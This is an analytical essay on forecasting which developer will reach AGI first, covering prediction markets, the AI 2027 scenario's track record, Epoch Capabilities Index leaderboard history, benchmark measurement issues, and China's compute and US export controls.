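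### Forecasts of who will be first

Far fewer people have tried to forecast who will develop AGI first than when it will arrive. The Metaculus question on the first developer had 98 forecasters in July 2026, compared with about 1,900 for the question on the date of general AI. The table compares two readings of the first-developer question with a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money.

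| Developer | Metaculus, November 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 35.2% | 33.1% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 21.6% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 26.4% | 12% |
| Number of participants | 61 | 78 | 60 |

On Metaculus, Google's parent Alphabet was the favourite in November 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic had gained almost nine percentage points and overtaken OpenAI, but Alphabet still led. With so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers could have caused a change of that size. The forecasters have never given any company much more than a one-in-three chance.

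The Manifold market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* had OpenAI and its partner Microsoft as the favourite. It gave 10% to xAI or another of Musk's companies and 9% to a government. Its trading volume was only about 4,670 units of play money. If nobody reveals AGI by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress towards it. A trader who thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely is therefore mostly betting on who will have the best technology at the end of 2029. The Information found two other Manifold markets that favoured Google DeepMind instead.

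Traders have been similarly unsure about much shorter periods. In April 2025 another small Manifold market, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, gave OpenAI a 32% chance, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%. The favourite's chance of leading in eight months was about as low as the favourite's chance of reaching AGI first, which was years away. The market had 43 traders, and its creator was to decide the winner by personal judgement.

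Traders bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, but the contracts on record there cover whether and when AGI will arrive, mostly at OpenAI, rather than which developer will be first. The Information reported prices of 11–15% for OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year, in an article that seems to date from late 2025. TechBullion reported a Kalshi price of 40% in January 2026 for AGI at OpenAI by 2030.

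The price of a contract that pays out on an announcement partly reflects whether OpenAI will choose to make one. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president spoke of AGI but the company did not mention it in its official posts, so a small difference in a contract's rules could decide who gets paid. Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price if they won't be paid until 2030. Monthly contracts on which company has the top-ranked model settle much sooner, but they cover only the next few weeks.

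A company's chance of ever being the first to reach AGI is also much higher than its chance of doing so by 2029. TechBullion reports that Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029. If Alphabet's 33% chance of being first were the same for early and late dates, its chance of reaching AGI first by 2029 would be about 8%. The true figure is probably lower, because an early AGI would favour the companies whose models lead now, while a later one would give a rich company such as Alphabet more time to use its money. A forecaster who moves the date of AGI from 2032 to 2027 therefore has reason to reconsider which company will be first. Neither Metaculus nor Manifold has a question that combines the date and the company.

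### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it includes dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue and much else. Published in April 2025, it describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

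| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Growth of METR's 80% time horizon | Central path in the authors' April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. Models started at 72% and gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. Progress on time horizons matched the forecasting model's central path, but it was only 0.66 times as fast as the path in the graph originally shared, which contained an error.

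When the authors averaged by category, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, though they think this is a worse measure. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis of newer data put the overall pace at about 75%. The authors graded their own work and chose how to combine the results, but they published the full list of predictions and outcomes, so others can weight them differently.

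At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between its publication and January 2027 become 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The events that the scenario places in 2027 would then run from about December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so their adjusted dates at 65% were later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

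These calculations assume that one pace applies to everything, but the measures gave very different results. The most important one for the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind schedule in 2025, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of that year. Lifland and colleagues say that by November 2026 the same measure was five months ahead of schedule, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right.

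The authors' own dates have moved in both directions. By February 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s, years later than in the scenario. From April they began to move them earlier:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
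| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November they moved earlier again, with SAR likely in 2027.

The AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the April change. METR had introduced a new set of tasks, newer models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change, which rests more on an impression of one model than on a measurement, alone brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

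If forecasters can tell which way their next revision will go, they should already have made it. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier three times in a row, which suggests they were reacting too slowly. This isn't strong evidence, because three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

### Benchmarks and the date of AGI

Experts have often underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a similar underestimate on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench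 Pro, a test of competitive programming. The panel expected a best score of 14% in 2026, but GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview came close to both figures on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters expected AI companies to earn only about half as much revenue as they did.

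It is harder to say how much a benchmark error should change an AGI forecast. The institute's experts gave even odds that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview's horizon, even METR's slowest trend reaches eight hours by about February 2027, more than three years early. One way to correct the experts' AGI date is to make it earlier by the same amount, which moves it from 2050 to about 2047. Another is to conclude that all progress is about five times as fast as they thought, which shortens the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 to about five and gives a date around 2031.

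The choice depends on what remains to be done after models master eight-hour software tasks. If the remaining work is of the same kind, only longer and in more fields, it makes sense to speed up the whole forecast. If the obstacles are of another kind, such as learning on the job or work that nobody can score automatically, forecasters can learn little from fast progress on software tasks about how long those obstacles will take to overcome. The weak results on real work at OpenAI and Google are a reason not to speed up the whole forecast by a factor of five. But a correction of only three years would mean that experts had learned almost nothing about the remaining work from their repeated underestimates, which is hard to believe.

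Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to test its methods, so nobody can judge AGI forecasters by whether they have been right about AGI before. A good record on other questions may not carry over to AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI systems that now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested earlier systems on questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", and they did significantly worse. The date of AGI is even less like the questions on which people and AI systems have built their records.

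The forecasts for 2027 will provide one of the first real tests. Zvi, in *AI #194*, warns against treating them as worthless if the predicted events don't happen that year, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates will be too early half the time. Suppose one forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the result favours the second forecaster by about 3 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.30), and if it does, the result favours the first by 14 to 1 (0.70 ÷ 0.05).

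## What leaderboard history says about later leaders

A simple way to predict who will reach AGI first is to assume that the company with the highest-ranked model now will stay ahead. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score and release date of every model it has rated, so anyone can check how well this rule would have worked since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times by the summer of 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

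### Changes of model and changes of company

In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI overtook one of its own models. In the other nine, one company overtook another. From the release of Claude 3 Opus to the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, OpenAI led for 80% of the time, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leading company by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174.

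The table below compares the leader on the first day of each month from March 2024 with later leaders, up to 1 August 2026. The last column shows how well a forecaster would have done by always naming OpenAI.

| Time ahead | Starting dates | Same model led | Same company led | OpenAI led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 12 months | 18 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| 24 months | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

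On 1 July 2024, for example, Anthropic led with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI led three months after that date with o1-mini, and twelve months after it with o3-pro. Anthropic led again twenty-four months after it, with Claude Fable 5.

Predicting that the current leader would still be ahead was therefore right about half the time, at both three and twelve months. The twelve-month predictions were right in nine of the twelve cases where OpenAI led and in none of the six where Anthropic or Google led. Always predicting OpenAI would have been right more often, but nobody could have known that in March 2024.

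These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. The periods overlap, so the six cases for Anthropic and Google come from only three spells in the lead. In the last row, two of the four successes are Anthropic's leads in the summers of 2024 and 2026, although OpenAI led for most of the time between them. Epoch AI calculated the early scores afterwards, so a forecaster in 2024 would have seen different rankings.

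### Release dates

The lead on a leaderboard can change often between two companies whose technology is equally good. Suppose both companies improve by 15 ECI points a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the best models since April 2024. They take turns releasing models, each releasing one every four months. Every new model then comes out two months after the competitor's latest one and beats it by 2.5 points, so the lead changes six times a year.

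At the same rate, a model released three months after another would score 3.75 points higher. Of the 17 models that took the lead, only o1-mini and o1, which introduced reasoning, beat the previous record by more than that. The median margin was 2 points, or less than two months of progress.

Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but it came out 47 days later. The frontier normally advances 1.9 points in that time, so GPT-5.5 Pro was more advanced for its release date. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was ahead in June. It may have had nothing better than GPT-5.5 Pro ready, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July, scored slightly lower.

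Frequent releases give a company more chances to hold the record. Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records in one version of its study of whether AI progress had accelerated, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. This adjustment helps when measuring the whole field, but it can't correct for the delay when a company finishes a model in March and releases it in June, because release dates don't show when training ended. Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep for their own use, such as Anthropic's three unreleased models of autumn 2026.

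### How uncertain the scores are

Epoch AI's 90% interval is 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors in the two scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the chance that Fable 5 was really the better model would be about 61%.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have switched places on Epoch AI's index. In June, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in a later Epoch AI table, and Fable 5 was back in front by 0.8 in the September edition. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, and in July it announced seven new benchmarks for the index.

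Such small differences can change the record of who led. If GPT-5.5 Pro had kept the lead through that summer, the same company would have led twelve months later in 11 of 18 cases instead of 9, and twenty-four months later in 2 of 6 cases instead of 4.

A single score also hides models' different strengths. Ho and colleagues compared benchmark results with their index's predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models tended to do the reverse. So adding programming tests to an index would tend to raise Anthropic's position, and adding image tests would tend to raise Google's. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score once it has results from four benchmarks, so two models' scores can come from largely different tests.

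### Tests that stop separating the leaders

The index rests on an equation that relates a model's capability, C, to the difficulty of a benchmark, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The parameter s sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With s set at 1, half a unit more capability raises that score to 62%. For a model four units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the score only from 98.2% to 98.9%. A few faulty questions or unlucky attempts can outweigh such a small difference, so a test that most leading models nearly pass can't rank them.

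Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, revised its Intelligence Index on 4 September partly for this reason. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. It also corrected errors in the answer key of another test and stopped one grading system from marking slow but correct programs as failures. Finally, it raised the share of private tests, whose questions or answers developers haven't seen, from 20% to 40% of the index, which made it harder for developers to train for the index.

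GPT-6 Astra's rank changed as Artificial Analysis revised the index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* summarises an early result in which Astra performed about as well as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 4 September version, Astra scored 4 points higher than Sol and ranked second to Claude Fable 5.1. Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Astra was 6 points above Sol and shared first place at 53 points.

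The two tied models also differed greatly in test results and price. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line, against 52% for Fable 5.1, but it did worse than Sol on a test of tasks from 44 occupations. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so they would not have tied under a definition of AGI that includes a price limit.

### Harnesses, refusals and selective reporting

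A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, and the difference in harness accounts for the gap. A competitor that scored 80% with its own harness would rank above Astra's first result and below its second.

The neutral result is better for comparing models, because every model runs in the same harness. The higher result may better reflect what OpenAI can do, since a company automating its research will use its best harness. But a good harness may not keep a company ahead for long, because competitors can build similar memory features much faster than they can train a new model.

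Safeguards can also affect a model's ranking. Claude Fable 5 declined some requests that its safeguards flagged, and testers could pass these to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis used the older model on roughly 8% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 got half of those right, counting all of those tasks as failures instead would lower the score by 4 percentage points. Testers might reasonably include the older model's answers to measure what customers get. Measuring what Fable 5 itself can do requires a version without the safeguards, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

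Developers can also choose which results people see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Testing many versions and publishing the best score exaggerates ability even if nobody cheats. If a company tests ten equally good versions and random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points too high.

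### Google's slight lead in March 2026

The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported on 9 March that many analysts saw Google DeepMind as slightly ahead in the race to AGI. The main evidence was that Gemini 3 Pro, in its "Deep Think" mode, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. Exame added that the lead was unclear on a broader view, and that one test can't measure general intelligence.

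The comparison was already out of date when the article was published, because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-5.1, including GPT-5.4 Pro four days earlier. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 on Epoch AI's index and Google's best model scored 154.6, which put OpenAI ahead by about three months of progress.

Google then fell further behind. By the end of July, it had released no model with a higher ECI score, while OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed 161. Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers in September, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot and Z.ai.

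A forecaster who ruled Google out at that point would also have been wrong. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* credits Google's next models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, with setting the standard at the frontier before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Gemini 4 Carbon still beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%, but trailed it by nearly 9 points on a programming test. Within about eight months, someone following the rankings could have seen Google as the leader, seventh and one of the top three.

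### Whether growth rates predict better

A small difference in growth rates soon matters more than a small lead. Suppose company A has an ECI score of 166 and gains 14 points a year, while company B has 164 and gains 16. After one year, both score 180. B is 4 points ahead after three years and 8 points ahead after five, or about half a year of progress.

Growth rates are hard to measure, though this makes them look like the better guide. The intervals above imply a standard error of about 2 points for each score. If the errors are independent, comparing two companies' growth over one year, from two scores each, gives a standard error of about 4 points, twice the difference between A's and B's growth. Over three years the error falls to about 1.3 points a year, but by then B has already overtaken A. The error would also be smaller with more models per company, or if the companies' scores shared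 some of their errors.

Companies' models also don't keep improving at the same rate. The next table gives the ECI scores, from Epoch AI's September list, of each American developer's best released model as of 1 August each year.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gain, 2024–25 | Gain, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 128.8 | 147.5 | 161.7 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Google | 127.2 | 145.8 | 154.6 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
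| Anthropic | 130.0 | 143.0 | 162.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| Meta | 129.0 | 133.0 | 154.3 | 4.1 | 21.3 |
| xAI | not rated | 146.9 | 153.9 | – | 7.0 |

OpenAI and Google improved fastest in the first year, but in the second they improved less than Anthropic and Meta, which had been the slowest. Extending the first year's gains would have put OpenAI at 166 in August 2026, Google at 165, Anthropic at 156 and Meta at 137. Anthropic came first instead, and Meta finished almost level with Google.

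Some of this reversal comes from release dates. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after the 2025 reading, and including it in that reading would cut the company's second-year gain from 14.2 to 11.7 points. A low score one year also makes a large gain the next year easier, because catching up takes less compute than leading. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might just be catching up on the ECI, or might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat with every model.

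Companies can catch up especially quickly in a single field. On the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10% in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88%, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The growth rate of the best model in the whole field has been much steadier. Epoch AI finds that record scores have risen roughly in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, whichever company set them. Growth rates are therefore more useful for forecasting when the frontier will reach a given score than which company will get there first. Two years of company growth rates were no better than rankings for predicting which company would be first.

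### When a present lead would matter

Rankings still help to separate serious contenders from the rest. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led since March 2023. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their paper's scale. The frontier advanced 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the gap was equivalent to four or five months of progress.

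Large gaps are more informative than small ones, because timing and measurement error can't easily explain them. In August 2025, Meta was 14.5 points behind OpenAI, a gap equal to about a year of progress. Over the next year it gained more than any other company in the table, but it was still 8 points behind the leader. The leading group can change, though. In August 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was second only to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly ahead of OpenAI's best model.

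A small lead also matters more if AGI arrives soon. In the example of companies A and B, if AGI required a score of 175, A would get there in 7.7 months and B in 8.3, so the present leader would win. If it required 215, A would need 42 months and B about 38, because B's faster growth would have had time to overcome A's lead.

A feedback loop would leave less time to overtake the leader. Two companies that accelerate in the same way, one month apart, would stay one month apart, but the gap in capability between them would grow. Globaia reports AI Futures Project forecasts for two cases. If Anthropic's speed-up was a one-time jump, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the earlier pace. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, 2027 will bring four to five years of progress at that pace. A competitor one month behind would then trail by about two months of progress at the earlier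 pace in the first case, and by four to five months in the second.

A lead in AI research and programming would matter more for such a loop than a lead in the overall index. Todd thinks programming by AI agents is more important than mathematics for starting the loop, so he would pay most attention to Anthropic's version of the ECI, which he thinks gives such programming more weight. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 62 in September on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, so neither had a clear public lead in that work. A competitor with more compute could also accelerate faster than the leader and overtake it during the loop.

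September's leader also may not be the leader when a loop begins. Artificial Analysis already recommends a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its *GPT-6 Astra* page, and ranked the successor second when it came out (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the lead keeps changing about every seven weeks, it will change about seven times by December 2027 and about 37 times by December 2031.

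## Whether a Chinese developer could be first

No Chinese company has held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American leaders, even though Chinese developers have access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. But staying close behind a leader takes much less compute than overtaking one, so the short lag may be a poor measure of China's chance of reaching AGI first.

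### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. This gap was also a fair measure of China's position, because the highest-scoring open model was Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. The gap may become a worse measure because Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models closed, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition.

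At the frontier's usual rate of about 15 points a year, gaining 8 points takes more than six months, not four. The two figures can differ because a lag in months is usually measured from the first closed model with the same score, and the frontier may have jumped since then. For instance, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

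The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

The AI Futures Project suspects that the ECI understates the gap. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so a four-month lag would mean a Chinese equivalent by August, but the project's forecasters doubted that one existed. *How far behind are open models?* also supports this suspicion, finding that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference may arise because testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade their performance.

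Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the newest Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. That could be true even if the gap at the frontier is eight months, because many customers don't need the best model. For the race to AGI, four to eight months seems a reasonable range for the gap between released models, but the gap between unreleased models is unknown.

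### How to stay close with less compute

Kimi K2.5 is a clear case of catch-up progress. Moonshot trained it with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150.0.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, makes it cheaper still. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and says OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three companies have a commercial interest in stopping it. But Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who said Chinese developers use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. The saving could be large, since OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

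A developer can only distil a model it can query. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which may be one reason no Chinese equivalent had appeared by August. If American companies use their best models internally for longer before selling them, distillation will help Chinese developers less, and the gap will probably grow just as AI begins to speed up research.

### China's share of the world's compute

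ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad. Its total is equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s.

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
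| Chips rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That is about 14% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. Without the rented chips, the share is about 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which covers where chips have ended up since 2022, estimates about 10% for China and 72% for the United States. The scenario *AI 2027* gave China 12%, and the AI Futures Project still considered that reasonable in August 2026, though it said it didn't have a good sense of the true figure.

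In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimates how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also gets about 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished, but the second estimate involves so much guesswork that the agreement could be a coincidence. The amount of smuggled compute is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's.

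OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China as a whole therefore had about two-thirds more compute than OpenAI, but Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and many others had to share it. The Chinese government could improve one developer's position by pooling the chips. *AI 2027* predicted that it would do so in mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this by August. A pooled project would have to work with many kinds of chip in several countries.

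Chinese developers have less money to buy compute, too. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Chinese chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. They will provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which will be equivalent to 23 million. The gap between the US and China is wider because Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips.

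Even Huawei's 4% relies on foreign parts. Its best chip of 2025 used processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips are much less powerful. US export controls prevent China from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030.

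These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but running a model depends more on the speed of a chip's memory. Huawei's newest chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, if Epoch AI's guess about its price is right. China's disadvantage may therefore be smaller in serving customers than in training frontier models.

Some Chinese companies say they can already train large models on domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. But a large model isn't necessarily close to the frontier. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get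 them.

Electricity is a smaller problem for China. Anthropic, which is generally pessimistic about Chinese developers' resources, describes the country's energy as abundant and cheap. China needs this because Huawei's chips use more power for the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt on the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), compared with about 900 for OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Cheap electricity helps Huawei run inefficient chips, but it can't replace the chips Huawei is unable to produce. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

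### Export controls up to November 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that met the limits but were nearly as powerful as the originals, so the government tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

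The H200, a much stronger chip, could have changed the balance of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Since an H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, they would have more than doubled China's 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Chinese orders were still awaiting approval when ChinaTalk made its count. By late November, Nvidia had said it had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to a Verge article quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

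Smugglers have supplied some of the chips that Nvidia may not sell. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Straits Times, cites documents that show Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required an American licence. One company had offered a rack of 72 of them as security for a loan, and Bloomberg matched the rack's serial number to a manufacturer's warranty database. Another company had listed a second Blackwell server. The data centre has ties to Alice Huang, founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that it sent the hardware there.

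The documents prove that some Blackwell chips reached China, but they cover only equipment pledged for loans and can't show how many others did. Trade records suggest that more did. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese developers can rent chips abroad more easily than they can smuggle them, and US export law did not cover such rentals until November 2026. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that large training runs would be possible from that distance, but the Financial Times report suggests they are.

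A new American rule covers these rentals. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that data centres already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that shipments of advanced chips to several Southeast Asian countries also need export licences.

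On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The article, which CNA reprinted as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Cloud companies complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Lenders had stopped providing about $500 million of credit for one project that planned to serve ByteDance.

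If Chinese developers lost all their rented compute, their total compute would fall by 36% on ChinaTalk's figures. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites research that puts the rented share at about 24%. The loss will probably be smaller at first, because existing data centres can apply for licences and some developers may find other suppliers. But the rule affects the chips that Chinese companies use for their most important training runs, so it could do more harm than the lost share of compute suggests.

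### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its policy paper in May 2026, before these restrictions. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and warfare. In the first, the US government blocks smuggling, offshore rental and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it leaves these routes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute produces a lead in algorithms, and more so as AI systems take over research.

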